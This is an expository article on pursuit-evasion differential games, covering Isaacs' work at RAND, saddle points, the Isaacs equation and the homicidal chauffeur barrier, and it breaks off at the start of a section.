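# Pursuit-evasion as a differential game: saddle-point strategies for two opposed sides, and the extension to many pursuers

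## What is a pursuit game, and what would count as solving it?

A pursuit-evasion game is a mathematical model of a chase in which one or more pursuers try to catch one or more evaders. Time runs continuously, and each player can change course in response to the others. These games are part of differential game theory, the branch of game theory that uses differential equations to describe how a situation changes as opponents act on it. The early problems involved missiles and aircraft. *An Introduction to Pursuit-evasion Differential Games* (Weintraub, Pachter and Garcia, 2020) also lists surveillance, navigation and the study of biological behaviour as uses.

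Chase problems are much older than the theory of pursuit games. According to *A classic chase problem solved from a physics perspective* (Mungan, 2005), the French mathematician Pierre Bouguer solved a famous one in 1732. A target moves along a straight line at constant speed, a pursuer always heads straight at it, and the problem is to find the pursuer's path and the time it needs to catch the target. The target's course and the pursuer's rule are fixed in advance, so calculus is enough to solve it. In a pursuit game, both sides choose how to move.

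### Isaacs at RAND

Rufus Isaacs, an engineer turned mathematician, took that step at the RAND Corporation, which then worked mainly on military problems for the US Air Force. He joined in 1948, having already worked on guided missiles in the aircraft industry. In recollections reprinted in MacTutor's *Rufus Philip Isaacs*, he describes how his colleagues went through one scheme after another for homing a missile in on an aircraft, such as a collision course or constant bearing navigation (steering so that the direction from missile to target stays the same). Each scheme looked good until someone asked what would happen if the aircraft did this or that. Isaacs concluded that no one could determine the best pursuit without also asking "what optimal evasive scheme for the aircraft?" The best evasion depends in turn on the pursuit, so the two have to be calculated together.

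Isaacs's first report on the subject, *Games of Pursuit*, dates from November 1951. Initial enthusiasm for it soon faded. He remembered other mathematicians' verdicts as "Too hard", "Not rigorous" and "No existence theorem". A journal rejected the paper, and Isaacs found this understandable, as he came to think its treatment of continuous games was crude and slightly wrong. *Rufus Philip Isaacs and the Early Years of Differential Games* (Breitner, 2003) relates that he summed up his research in four more memoranda around the time he left RAND, in the winter of 1954/55. One of them, *Differential Games II* (1954), examined what a differential game is mathematically. The work appeared only in RAND's own series until 1965, when Isaacs published his book *Differential Games*, whose first four chapters are revised versions of the reports. The book won that year's Lanchester Prize, an operations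 research award, according to INFORMS, the field's American professional society.

For Isaacs, solving a pursuit game meant finding the answer to that particular game, whereas a mathematician may want a proof that every game of some class has a solution. He defended his preference in the book's preface, reprinted in MacTutor's *Reviews of Isaacs' Differential Games*, where he said he thought the new phenomena of the theory could hardly have come to light without the emphasis on specific problems. *Solution and Optimal Strategies for a Differential Game of Pursuit-Evasion* (2026) still follows his usage, describing the task as estimating the value of the game and constructing the players' best strategies.

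### The parts of a game

In a simple pursuit game, a pursuer moving at speed 2 chases an evader moving at speed 1 on an open plane with no obstacles. They start 10 units apart, and the chase ends when their positions coincide, which is called point capture. The speed ratio k, the pursuer's speed divided by the evader's, is 2.

The **state** of a game is the list of numbers that describes the chase at an instant. Here it consists of four coordinates, two for each body, although only the distance between them turns out to matter. A body that cannot turn on the spot, such as a car, adds its heading to the list. The **control** is what each body chooses from moment to moment, in this case its direction of travel. Both bodies have **simple motion**: bounded speed, and a direction that can change at any instant. Bernhard (2015), in *Pursuit-Evasion Games and Zero-sum Two-person Differential Games*,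 writes the general case as

ẋ = f(t, x, u, v),

where x is the state, ẋ its rate of change, u the pursuer's control and v the evader's.

A control is a course steered over time. A strategy is a rule for steering, and a **feedback strategy** sets the steering as a function of the current state. Pure pursuit, the rule in Bouguer's problem, is a feedback strategy in which the pursuer always heads for the evader's current position. In the usual set-up, both sides know the state exactly and without delay, but neither knows the control the other is applying at that moment.

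The **payoff** is the number that the pursuer tries to minimize and the evader tries to maximize. In the example, it is the time until capture. The game is **zero-sum** because one side's gain is the other's loss. Another possible payoff is the distance between the two sides when a fixed time runs out. If capture never happens, Bernhard sets the payoff to infinity, so the pursuer prefers any capture, however late, to none.

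Isaacs divided the problem into two parts. The first, the **game of kind**, is to determine whether the pursuer can force capture from a given starting state. The second, the **game of degree**, is to find the payoff under best play. In the open plane with simple motion and point capture, the game of kind is easy. A faster pursuer always wins, and an evader at least as fast as its pursuer escapes by running directly away. The game of kind is already hard when a fast car chases a pedestrian who can turn on the spot.

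### Saddle point and value

In the example's game of degree, suppose the pursuer uses pure pursuit. Its motion shortens the distance at rate 2, and the evader can lengthen it at a rate of at most 1, by running directly away. The distance therefore shrinks at a rate of at least 1 whatever the evader does, so capture comes no later than time 10.

Suppose instead that the evader always runs directly away from the pursuer. Its motion lengthens the distance at rate 1, and the pursuer can shorten it at a rate of at most 2. The distance therefore shrinks at a rate of at most 1, so capture comes no earlier than time 10. When both follow these rules, the chase is straight and lasts 10/(2 − 1) = 10. Both halves of the argument hold however the opponent plays.

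Write J(φ, ψ) for the time until capture when the pursuer uses strategy φ and the evader uses ψ. A pair (φ∗, ψ∗) is a **saddle point** if, for every other φ and ψ,

J(φ∗, ψ) ≤ J(φ∗, ψ∗) ≤ J(φ, ψ∗).

On the left, the pursuer keeps to φ∗ while the evader tries something else, and the evader is caught no later than before. On the right, the evader keeps to ψ∗ while the pursuer tries something else, and the evader is caught no sooner. Neither side gains by deviating alone. The term "saddle point" comes from the surface of a saddle, whose middle is the highest point in one direction and the lowest in the other.

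The **value** V is the payoff that each side can guarantee whatever the other does. In symbols,

V = inf_φ sup_ψ J(φ, ψ) = sup_ψ inf_φ J(φ, ψ).

Here inf and sup are the lowest and highest levels that a choice can reach or approach. In the first expression the pursuer picks a rule and the evader then picks the reply that is worst for the pursuer; in the second the evader picks first. Going first can never help, so the second expression is never larger than the first. If there is a saddle point, the two are equal, because by its left-hand inequality the pursuer can keep the time to at most J(φ∗, ψ∗), and by its right-hand inequality the evader can keep it to at least that. Some games might have a gap between the two expressions and hence no value, though this does not arise in the example.

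Solving a pursuit game in Isaacs' sense means determining, for every starting state, whether the pursuer can force capture (the game of kind) and, where it can, giving the value as a function of the state together with a strategy for each side. In the straight chase, where the evader's speed is 1 and the pursuer's is k > 1, the value is V = r/(k − 1), where r is the current distance. The pursuer heads straight at the evader, and the evader runs straight away. Few games have such a simple solution. In general, the value must satisfy a partial differential equation, the Isaacs equation, from which the strategies follow.

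Solving a pursuit game gives each player its opponents' best strategies as well as its own. *Multiple Pursuer Multiple Evader Differential Games* (2019), which deals with defenders who intercept attackers before they reach a border, points out that a defender therefore does not have to guess where an attacker is heading. If an attacker departs from its best strategy, the defender's guarantee still holds.

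### What the guarantee is worth against a mistake

Suppose the evader in the example makes a mistake and runs in a straight line at right angles to the line that initially joins it to the pursuer. How long does pure pursuit take to catch it?

Let r be the distance between the pursuer and the evader, and let s be how far the pursuer lags behind the evader, measured along the evader's course. If θ is the angle between their directions of travel, r changes at rate cos θ − 2 and s at rate 1 − 2 cos θ. The angle varies during the chase, but the cos θ terms cancel in the sum 2r + s, which falls at the constant rate 3. The sum starts at 20, since s is initially zero, and reaches 0 at capture, so capture takes 20/3, or about 6.67. Chashchina and Silagadze (2009), in *The dog-and-rabbit chase problem as an exercise in introductory kinematics*, reach the same result by an equivalent route and give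 the general formula T = LV/(V² − u²) for a dog of speed V that starts at distance L from a rabbit of speed u.

The mistake shortens the evader's time before capture by a third. If the pursuer had known the evader's course in advance, it could have caught the evader even sooner by running straight to the meeting point, along the hypotenuse of a right-angled triangle. The capture time t would then satisfy (2t)² = 10² + t², which gives t ≈ 5.77. As Weintraub and colleagues note, once one side's behaviour is fixed, the game becomes a one-sided optimal control problem, and the best steering is often different from that in the two-sided game.

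The same two calculations work for any straight course:

| Evader's course, as an angle from "directly away" | Time under pure pursuit | Time if the pursuer knows the course |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 10 | 10 |
| 60° | 8.33 | 7.68 |
| 90° | 6.67 | 5.77 |
| 120° | 5.00 | 4.34 |
| 180° | 3.33 | 3.33 |

Aiming ahead of the evader can lengthen the chase if the evader doesn't take the course the pursuer expects. Suppose the pursuer expects the right-angled course and sets off at the matching angle, 30° to one side of the evader, but the evader runs directly away. After one unit of time the distance is about 9.32. If both play their saddle-point strategies from there, the chase lasts about 10.32 in all, which is longer than the guaranteed time. Aiming ahead would have saved 0.9 if the evader had taken the right-angled course. Whether to risk it depends on how likely the evader is to make that mistake,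 which the value of the game doesn't measure.

A feedback strategy lets the pursuer keep any time the evader loses by playing badly. If the evader switches to optimal play after 4 units of time on the right-angled course, the distance is then about 3.07, and the value from that state is the same. Capture therefore comes at about 7.07.

If the pursuer can also see the evader's current velocity, pure pursuit is not the only strategy that guarantees capture by time 10. The pursuer can instead use constant bearing navigation, one of the schemes from the RAND discussions, in which it matches the evader's sideways motion and uses the rest of its speed to close in. Against the right-angled course, the distance then shrinks at √(2² − 1²) ≈ 1.73, and capture comes at 5.77 with no advance knowledge of the course. The closing speed never drops below 1 on any course, so capture by time 10 is still guaranteed.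 The best strategy therefore depends on what each side can observe, which the definition of the game must specify.

The saddle-point inequality guarantees only that an evader's deviation will not lengthen the chase. In harder games it can be difficult to see how to profit from an opponent's errors. Macias, Becerra and colleagues, in *Image Feedback based Optimal Control and the Value of Information*, study a wheeled robot chasing an evader that can move in any direction. They observe that the evader cannot delay capture by dropping below its top speed, but that it is not immediately clear how the pursuer could exploit the slowdown. According to *Feedback Strategies for Hypersonic Pursuit of a Ground Evader* (2021), a pursuer that plays optimally in its game can catch a badly playing target before the saddle-point time.

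Pure pursuit works well here because of the simple motion and the choice of payoff. In *Prying Pedestrian Surveillance-Evasion* (2024), an agile pursuer tries to keep an evader inside its surveillance region for as long as possible. The pursuer's best strategy can include getting in front of the evader and letting the evader overtake. Against the same evader strategy, this almost always keeps the evader in the region longer than pure pursuit does.

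### Agents and sides

So far each side has consisted of one body. With more bodies, "player" becomes ambiguous, since authors use it for both a single ship and a whole fleet. It is safer to call each moving body an **agent**, and a group of agents that share one payoff and their information a **side**.

Weintraub and colleagues study two pursuers chasing one evader. The state has six coordinates, and there are three headings to choose, but the two pursuers count mathematically as one player. They choose their headings jointly to minimise the time until either of them captures the evader, and the evader chooses its heading to maximise that time. The saddle-point inequality carries over unchanged, with φ now a joint rule for both pursuers, and the same would be true of twenty pursuers. Under this kind of cooperation, no pursuer may withhold information or prefer to make the capture itself.

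Whether agents are opponents depends on their payoffs, not on how many there are. At Hughes Aircraft, Isaacs worked on avoiding collisions between aircraft and ships. Two aircraft that both want to stay apart are on the same side. He could use the same mathematics as for a chase, except that both aircraft maximise the payoff, whereas in a chase one side maximises it and the other minimises it.

If each pursuer in the two-pursuer chase wants the capture for itself, the game has three players with three payoffs. The most one can then ask for in general is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. Although its definition resembles that of a saddle point, a Nash equilibrium does not protect a player when others deviate. If one pursuer strays from its equilibrium strategy, the other may end up worse off even if it keeps to its own.

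## How does Isaacs' method find the best strategies for both sides?

In the straight chase, we could guess a rule for each side and check it. For harder games, Isaacs' method derives the strategies from V(x), the value of the game from state x. It finds V by starting from the moment of capture and working backward.

### From the tenet of transition to the Isaacs equation

Isaacs began from a principle he called the **tenet of transition**. If both sides play optimally from some state, then their play from any later state they reach must also be optimal. If either side had a better continuation from that later state, it could have improved its result for the whole chase by switching to it there. The one-player form is now better known as the principle of optimality of Richard Bellman, Isaacs' colleague at RAND.

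Apply the principle to a short time step h, with the time until capture as the payoff. The motion obeys ẋ = f(x, u, v), so during the step the state moves from x to about x + h f(x, u, v). The value at x is h plus the value at the new state, where the pursuer picks its control u to make the total small and the evader picks v to make it large:

V(x) ≈ min_u max_v [h + V(x + h f(x, u, v))].

For small h, the value at the new state is roughly V(x) + h ∇V·f. Here ∇V, the gradient, lists the rates at which V changes with each coordinate of the state, and the dot product adds up each rate times the speed of that coordinate. V(x) now cancels from both sides. Dividing by h and letting h shrink to zero gives

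min_u max_v [1 + ∇V(x)·f(x, u, v)] = 0.

This is the **Isaacs equation**. His book covers it under the heading "The Main Equation", according to the contents list on AbeBooks. The equation means that when both sides play optimally, the remaining time falls by one unit per unit of time. The expression in square brackets is the Hamiltonian, H. If the payoff depends only on how the chase ends, for instance on the final distance, the 1 drops out of the equation.

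In a chase, each body's control affects only its own motion, so the Hamiltonian splits into a part that contains u and a part that contains v. It therefore makes no difference which side chooses first. Some other differential games lack this property, which can affect whether they have a value. Once ∇V is known at a state, each side finds its best control there by minimizing or maximizing its own part. Because ∇V depends on the current state, the result is a feedback strategy.

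For the straight chase, let x be the position of the evader relative to the pursuer. With an evader of speed 1 and a pursuer of speed k > 1, ẋ = v − ku, where u and v are the two directions of travel. The Isaacs equation becomes

min_u max_v [1 + ∇V·v − k ∇V·u] = 0.

The evader does best to move in the direction of ∇V, which makes ∇V·v equal to |∇V|. The pursuer does best to move in the same direction, because its term has a minus sign. The equation then becomes 1 + |∇V| − k|∇V| = 0, so |∇V| = 1/(k − 1).

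The value found earlier, V = r/(k − 1), passes this test. The distance r grows fastest in the direction from the pursuer to the evader, by one unit per unit of length, so the gradient of V points that way and has length 1/(k − 1). This gradient gives the strategies guessed earlier. If capture happens at a distance l instead of zero, the value is (r − l)/(k − 1) and the strategies are the same. *Value of Multi-pursuer Single-evader Pursuit-evasion Game with Terminal Cost of Evader's Position* (Huang, Liang et al., 2025) derives the same expression by geometry, as the farthest that the evader can run before a given pursuer gets within its capture radius.

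### The verification theorem

The derivation assumed that the value exists and has a gradient, without proving either. The **verification theorem** starts instead from a candidate function V, which may be found by any means. If V has a continuous gradient, satisfies the Isaacs equation at every state before capture, is positive at those states and equals zero at capture, then V is the value of the game. The controls u∗(x) and v∗(x) that attain the minimum and the maximum in the equation then form a saddle point.

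If the pursuer uses u∗, no choice of v by the evader can raise 1 + ∇V·f above zero, so V falls at a rate of at least 1. Since V starts at V(x₀), it must reach zero, which means capture, by time V(x₀). If the evader uses v∗, no choice of u by the pursuer can push 1 + ∇V·f below zero, so V falls at a rate of at most 1 and capture comes no earlier than V(x₀). In the straight chase, this is the earlier argument about how fast the distance can shrink, with V in place of the distance.

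The theorem replaces a comparison of all possible courses with a calculation at each state. In *Pursuit-Evasion Between a Velocity-Constrained Double-Integrator Pursuer and a Single-Integrator Evader* (2025), for example, the pursuer has to build up speed, and the best strategies depend on whether it can catch the evader before reaching maximum speed. The capture time is given only as the solution of an equation. The proof differentiates that equation to get the gradient of V, substitutes the gradient into the Isaacs equation, and checks that V is continuous where the strategies switch. The smooth version of the theorem also requires the gradients to match there.

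A plausible strategy can fail if it hasn't been checked this way. In *The Complete Differential Game of Active Target Defense*, Garcia, Casbeer and Pachter (2020) study a missile that attacks a slower aircraft while a second missile, as fast as the first, tries to intercept the attacker. In an earlier published solution, the attacker used pure pursuit because that minimises the time to reach the aircraft. Garcia and his co-authors give a counterexample in which the attacker should win, but pure pursuit lets the aircraft and its defender cooperate so that the defender intercepts the attacker first. In their own solution, the payoff is the distance between the aircraft and its defender at the moment of capture, which the attacker maximises. They derive the game's value as an explicit function of the six position coordinates, show that its gradient is continuous, and confirm that it satisfies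 the Isaacs equation.

### Working backward from capture

The theorem tests a candidate but does not supply one. At first, V is known only on the **terminal surface**, the set of states at which the chase ends. In the straight chase with capture radius l, this is the circle r = l. *A Surveillance Game between a Differential Drive Robot and an Omnidirectional Agent* (2024) applies the method to a wheeled robot trying to keep a faster evader within its sensing range, and describes the key idea as integrating the equations of motion backward from the game's ending configurations.

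Not every point of the terminal surface can end a well-played game. Let n be the direction that points straight out of the capture set at a given point of its boundary. The **usable part** consists of the points where

min_u max_v n·f(x, u, v) < 0,

so that the pursuer can drive the state inward whatever the evader does. In the straight chase, the left-hand side is 1 − k at every point. The whole circle is usable if the pursuer is faster, and none of it is if the pursuer is slower.

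*The Synthesis of Optimal Control Laws Using Isaacs' Method* (Pachter and Weintraub, 2021) applies the method to a problem with only one player. A point mass slides along a line under a force of at most 1 in either direction, and the player tries to bring it nearly to rest near the origin in the least time. The state is the position and velocity, and the target is a circle of radius l around (0, 0). A point on the circle is usable if some allowed force can drive the state inward there. If l is at most 1, every point is usable except the two where the velocity is zero. If l is greater than 1, the points where the mass is more than 1 unit from the origin and still moving away are also unusable, because even full braking can't turn the state inward. For l = 2, these points make up a third of the circle. In pursuit games, the construction of the barrier usually begins at the edge of the usable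 part.

The next step is to find the gradient of V on the usable part. Capture happens there, so V is zero on that surface and its gradient is perpendicular to it. Therefore ∇V = a n for some positive number a, and substituting this into the Isaacs equation determines a. In the straight chase, a = 1/(k − 1).

With the state and the gradient known at the end of a path, two equations trace the path back. The first is the motion itself under best play, ẋ = f(x, u∗, v∗). The second comes from differentiating the Isaacs equation with respect to the state. Writing p for ∇V along the path, it is

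ṗ = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ p,

where ∂f/∂x is the table of rates at which the motion changes with the state, and the raised T swaps its rows and columns. The choices of u and v add nothing to this equation, because they are already optimal and a small change in them has no first-order effect. Isaacs ran both equations with time reversed and called them the **retrograde path equations**. The time τ spent going backward from the terminal surface is the time left until capture, so it is also the value at the state reached.

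For the sliding mass, the gradient determines when to brake. The best force is −1 when the velocity component of p is positive and +1 when it is negative. On a path that ends at angle θ on the circle, that component is proportional to sin θ + τ cos θ. With l = 1 and θ = 135°, the mass arrives at position −0.71 with velocity 0.71. The component changes sign at τ = 1, when the mass is at position −1.91 with velocity 1.71. The best play on this path is therefore to accelerate at full force up to that point and brake at full force for the last unit of time. Repeating the calculation for other angles gives a curve of switching points in the plane of position and velocity. The direction of the best force depends on which side of this curve the mass is on, so the strategy is a feedback rule.

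The terminal point where a backward path starts and the time τ along the path together specify a state. In a state space with n coordinates, the terminal point takes n − 1 numbers and τ takes one more, so the paths have just enough parameters to fill the space. If exactly one path passes through each state in a region, the paths define V and both strategies there. In some games the paths leave gaps or cross, and the solution then also needs singular surfaces.

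Pachter and Weintraub compare working backward from the usable part with finding a best course from one given starting state. When the starting state is given, the gradient is known only at the end of the course, so the calculation has to meet conditions at both ends and has to be redone for each new starting state. A backward calculation starts where both the state and the gradient are known. Pachter and Weintraub also recommend treating point capture as capture within a tiny radius and then letting the radius shrink to zero, because a point has no usable part to start from and no single normal direction.

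Isaacs' method gives a set of paths, but a pursuer in the middle of a chase needs to know what to do at its present state, so it must work out which path passes through that state. In the straight chase, the path is the line through the two bodies, but other games may require a numerical search. *From open-loop representations to closed-loop feedback implementations in differential games* (2026) points out that classical solutions usually give courses over time, not feedback rules. It tests the prying-pedestrian surveillance game with players who update their steering only at intervals. Near the states where the best headings change abruptly, a player can gain by updating more often than its opponent.

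### Why simple motion gives straight paths

Under simple motion, a body's velocity depends on the direction it chooses and not on its position. The function f therefore doesn't contain the state, so ∂f/∂x is zero and the second path equation reduces to ṗ = 0. The gradient components stay constant along the path. Each body's best heading depends only on its own components, so it stays constant too, and the body moves in a straight line.

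In the straight chase, p has length 1/(k − 1) and points outward from the capture circle. The backward paths are rays on which r = l + (k − 1)τ. Exactly one ray passes through each point outside the circle, and solving for τ gives V = (r − l)/(k − 1). The construction therefore derives the formula that the verification theorem could only confirm.

The argument works for any number of bodies, as long as all of them have simple motion. Rubio and Ruiz (2026), in *Escaping two moving sensing disks*, use it in a game where two pursuers try to keep a faster evader within sensing distance R of at least one of them. If only one pursuer matters, the evader runs straight away from it and escapes after time (R − d)/(1 − k), where d is their initial distance and k is now below 1. The gradient of this time has length 1/(1 − k), compared with 1/(k − 1) in the chase. If both pursuers matter, all three bodies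 still move in straight lines, towards a point where the edges of the two sensing disks will cross. These paths can look curved in axes that turn with the line between the pursuers, but only because the axes turn.

Straight paths made the candidates in this game easy to list, but proving that they give the value was harder. From some starting states, the evader can reach a gap between the disks at the instant it closes. The evader then escapes later than the candidate time by a definite amount, so the value jumps between neighbouring states. The smooth verification theorem doesn't cover such a jump, so Rubio and Ruiz had to prove separately that the pursuers can hold the evader for the full time.

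### Why there is no two-sided maximum principle

The path equations closely resemble those of Pontryagin's maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues in Moscow published in an early form in 1956. The principle applies to one controller with no opponent. Along a best course, a vector p obeys the equation ṗ = −(∂f/∂x)ᵀ p, the control gives the Hamiltonian its best value at every instant, and p never jumps. The principle is convenient because one can study a single course without knowing anything about the others.

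One extension to a chase has the pursuer minimise the Hamiltonian and the evader maximise it, with a single continuous p for both. D. L. Kelendzeridze, whose pursuit problem appears in the book by Pontryagin's group, used this method. According to Bernhard (1970), in *Linear Pursuit-Evasion Games and the Isotropic Rocket*, it is correct when one player knows the other's whole future control. Pontryagin found that it usually doesn't apply when neither side knows what the other will do. In his later encyclopedia article, Bernhard says there is no such principle for feedback strategies.

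To see why, first consider a driver with no opponent who has found the fastest course to a town. If the car is shifted slightly at some moment and the driver keeps the old steering, the remaining trip takes at least as long as V, the best possible time from the shifted position. With no shift, the two times are equal. When two smooth functions are equal at a point and one is never below the other, they have the same gradient there. The gradient of V therefore equals the gradient of the time under fixed steering, which changes continuously along the course, even where the steering switches abruptly.

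This comparison fails when there is an opponent. Suppose a pursuer starts 10 units behind an evader, moves twice as fast, and decides in advance to steer straight ahead for 10 units of time. It catches an evader that runs straight away but misses one that turns, whereas a pursuer that keeps correcting its heading would catch both. The time under fixed steering, with the evader free to respond, therefore no longer touches V, and there is no reason to expect the gradient to be continuous. The exception is when each side has a fixed course that is good enough against every course of the other. Such a pair is also a saddle point among feedback strategies, as Bernhard notes, and the two-sided equations then hold.

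The path equations hold wherever V is smooth, because p is the gradient of V there. They can fail at a kink, where two smooth pieces of V meet with different gradients. A problem with one controller can also have kinks. For example, a driver facing a lake is at a kink if the routes around both shores are equally fast. In such a problem, optimal paths can start at a kink of this kind but do not run into one later. In a game, an optimal path can reach a kink and continue with a different gradient, and the headings may then change abruptly.

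The size and location of such a jump depend on what each side could get by moving off the kink in either direction. Those alternatives lie on other paths, which may end at quite different points of the terminal surface. The analyst can't find them by examining a single path, and has to construct the whole field of paths and see how its pieces fit together.

Even with the right condition at the corner, solving the game can be very hard. Bernhard's 1970 thesis derives a general condition for such corners and applies it to a game of Isaacs' in which the pursuer is a rocket that can point its thrust in any direction. The equations for the surface where the best play switches were so complicated that he could not integrate them numerically in that study, and he could only conjecture what the complete solution looks like.

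The two-sided equations can still help find a candidate solution. Garcia and colleagues use them this way in their aircraft-and-missiles game. They can do so because no singular surfaces occur there and because they prove the result afterwards, by checking that the value they obtain solves the Isaacs equation.

### What Isaacs shared with Bellman and Pontryagin

Isaacs included the tenet of transition in his 1951 report. In the same years, Bellman was also at RAND, working on dynamic programming, a method for making decisions in stages that rests on the same idea. Isaacs later said that Bellman's principle was a special case of the tenet and appeared a little after it in the RAND seminars, but the two men disagreed about this at the time. *The Cold War and the Maximum Principle of Optimal Control* (Pesch and Plail, 2012) retells a memory of Wendell Fleming, a colleague of Isaacs and Bellman.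 After a seminar by Bellman, Isaacs remarked that his own methods could also solve the problem. Bellman denied it, and they argued until Isaacs gave up with a line adapted from Lewis Carroll: "If the Bellman says it three times, it must be true."

Pesch and Plail trace Bellman's equation to work by the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory in 1926. They also find an early form of the maximum principle in a 1950 RAND memorandum by Magnus Hestenes on the fastest flight paths for aircraft, six years before Pontryagin's group in Moscow published theirs. Pontryagin's group also came to the subject through interception problems, which air force officers brought to them. Isaacs had come to think the tenet "a mere truism" and mentioned it only by title in his book. He regretted this once Bellman's and Pontryagin's principles had become famous.

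Isaacs seems to have reached the rest of the method on his own. In the preface reprinted by MacTutor, he says he first saw the book by Pontryagin's group a few days after finishing his manuscript in March 1963. He recognised the same basic devices in it and described its technique as primarily one for one-player games. His contact with control theory had led him to replace two terms from his RAND reports with the now standard "state" and "control" variables. John Bather, who reviewed Isaacs' book, was surprised that Isaacs hadn't recognised how close his approach was to dynamic programming, and thought the backward integration was even closer to Pontryagin's principle.

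Others at RAND worked on the logic of the new games while Isaacs was solving particular ones. In *On Differential Games with Integral Payoff*, Berkovitz and Fleming (1955) used the calculus of variations, the older theory of best curves, to find conditions that a saddle point must satisfy, then strengthened them to guarantee one. Isaacs described Leonard Berkovitz's approach as temporarily fixing one player's strategy and treating the other player's choice as an ordinary optimization problem.

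Isaacs went furthest beyond the one-player theories in his study of barriers and singular surfaces. Bernhard credits him with inventing these ideas himself, along with some of the difficult corner conditions, while working through particular games. In the best known of those games, a fast car chases a pedestrian.

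## When can a fast but clumsy pursuer catch a slow, agile evader?

In the homicidal chauffeur game, which Isaacs posed in a 1951 report, a driver tries to run down a pedestrian in a large, empty car park. The car is faster, but its turning radius cannot be less than R, whereas the pedestrian can change direction at any instant. The pedestrian's only hope is to "delay until rescue", according to a passage quoted in The Magnet's *The Homicidal Chauffeur Problem*, so the payoff is the time until capture. Robertson, in *The Homicidal Chauffeur and Other Games*, suggests a destroyer and a submarine as another version of the game.

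Unlike a faster pursuer with simple motion, a car may be several times as fast as the pedestrian and still fail to catch them. Capture depends on the speed ratio and on how the capture radius compares with R.

### The chase as the driver sees it

*The Homicidal Chauffeur*, Merz's 1971 Stanford doctoral thesis, gives the fullest solution. Like Isaacs, Merz places the car at the origin, with the y-axis along its heading and the x-axis to its right. Because the pedestrian can turn on the spot, his position (x, y) in these coordinates is the whole state.

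Measure lengths in units of R, and time in units of the time the car needs to travel R. The car's speed and its greatest rate of turn are then both 1, and two parameters remain. One is the pedestrian's speed s = 1/k, where k is the speed ratio. The other is β, the capture radius divided by R. The equations of motion are

ẋ = −φy + s sin ψ,
ẏ = −1 + φx + s cos ψ.

Here φ is the car's rate of turn, from −1 for a full left turn to +1 for a full right turn, and ψ is the direction the pedestrian runs, measured clockwise from the car's heading. The terms in φ appear because, to the driver, a right turn makes everything around the car swing anticlockwise.

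The Isaacs equation becomes

min_φ max_ψ [1 − V_y − φS + s(V_x sin ψ + V_y cos ψ)] = 0, with S = yV_x − xV_y,

where V_x and V_y are the components of ∇V. Merz calls S the switch function. It is the rate at which the capture time rises as the pedestrian's bearing moves clockwise. Since φ appears only in the product φS, the car should turn fully right where S is positive and fully left where S is negative. Anything in between, including driving straight, can be optimal only where S stays at zero. The pedestrian runs in the direction of ∇V, at right angles to the curves of equal capture time. During a full turn, this direction rotates in the car's frame just fast enough to cancel the rotation of the frame, so on the ground he runs in a straight line.

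### The barrier

Suppose the pedestrian is on the capture circle, at an angle θ from the car's heading, and runs directly away from the car. The distance between them changes at the rate s − cos θ. Steering doesn't affect this rate, because it only changes θ. The usable part of the circle is therefore the front arc where cos θ > s. For k = 2, it extends 60° to either side of the heading.

At the edge of this arc, where θ = θ̄ and cos θ̄ = s, the pedestrian touches the capture circle with no closing speed and slips past. The **barrier** is the path that leads back from this point. With the car turning fully right, its equations are

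x = 1 − cos τ + (β − sτ) sin(θ̄ + τ),
y = sin τ + (β − sτ) cos(θ̄ + τ),

where τ is the time left until the touch. A full left turn gives the mirror image.

The gradient of V grows without limit near the barrier. Dividing the Isaacs equation by the length of ∇V makes the 1 vanish, which leaves a condition on the direction ν at right angles to the barrier:

min_φ max_ψ ν·f = 0.

A curve or surface with this property is **semipermeable**. *Deception in Asymmetric Information Homicidal Chauffeur Game* (Mahapatra, Jha and colleagues, 2025) describes how each side can prevent a crossing. If the car turns fully right, the pedestrian cannot cross the barrier outward, whichever way he runs. He can avoid being brought inward across it, however the car steers, by running in the direction ν, which points away from the area in which the car can hit him on its present turn. The state therefore crosses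 the barrier only if one of them plays badly.

Exarchos, Tsiotras and Pachter (2014) point out in *On the Suicidal Pedestrian Differential Game* that semipermeable curves depend only on how the players can move, not on the target or the payoff. The capture circle only selects the curve that starts at the edge of the circle's usable part. In harder games the barrier can consist of several pieces, and the analyst must also check that the corners between them "do not leak", a condition that Bernhard credits to the Stanford engineer John Breakwell, Merz's supervisor. Where a barrier separates capture from escape, theorems of the alternative ensure that from every starting state either the pursuer can force capture or the evader can escape.

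### The condition for capture from every start

*The Surveillance-Evasion Game of Degree* describes how Isaacs could draw the barrier with a piece of string. The string winds anticlockwise around a circle of radius s, whose centre (1, 0) is also the centre of the car's tightest right turn. Its free end runs straight from this circle towards the car, crossing the capture circle at the edge of the usable part. If the string is cut at that crossing and unwound while kept taut, its end traces the barrier.

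The construction also gives the condition for capture. The straight piece starts with length √(1 − s²) − β and grows by s for each unit of backward time. The end of the string comes closest to the line straight ahead of the car when the straight piece lies at right angles to that line. By then the string has turned through an angle of arcsin s, so the length of the straight piece is

√(1 − s²) − β + s arcsin s.

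It leaves the circle at a point exactly one unit to the right of the line ahead. If the straight piece is longer than one unit, the right and left barriers meet and close off a small area in front of the car. The car can catch a pedestrian who starts inside this area. One who starts outside can escape forever, by what Merz calls the sidestep tactic of the bullfighter. If the piece is shorter than one unit, the barriers leave a gap, and the car can force capture from every start. The condition is therefore

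β > √(1 − s²) + s arcsin s − 1.

Merz obtains the same threshold by finding when the barrier touches the y-axis tangentially, and Robertson derives it from congruent triangles. The threshold is about 0.128 at k = 2 and roughly 1/(2k²) for a fast car.

| Speed ratio k | Smallest β | Smallest capture radius if R = 10 m |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.020 | 0.20 m |
| 3 | 0.056 | 0.56 m |
| 2 | 0.128 | 1.28 m |
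| 1.5 | 0.232 | 2.32 m |
| 1.25 | 0.342 | 3.42 m |
| 1.1 | 0.454 | 4.54 m |

The threshold is above zero for every finite k, so no speed advantage guarantees point capture. Even just below the threshold, the car can do poorly. With R = 10 m, k = 2 and a capture radius of 1 m, it can catch a pedestrian straight ahead only if he starts within about 2.7 m of it.

The last row of the table needs a different formula. The string has a positive length at the start only if β² + s² < 1, and this condition fails at the threshold once s exceeds about 0.9. The barrier then starts where the capture circle crosses the circle of radius s. A pedestrian at this point can hold his position relative to the turning car. Merz gives the threshold for this case as an implicit equation, which simplifies to β² = 1 + s² − 2s sin(1/s).

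The inequality β² + s² < 1 means only that the barrier starts tangentially from the edge of the usable part. It is easy to confuse with the condition for capture, and Mahapatra and colleagues state that the capture time is finite whenever it holds. But the car with a 1 m capture radius has β² + s² = 0.26 and still cannot catch most pedestrians.

### Why the car may have to drive away first

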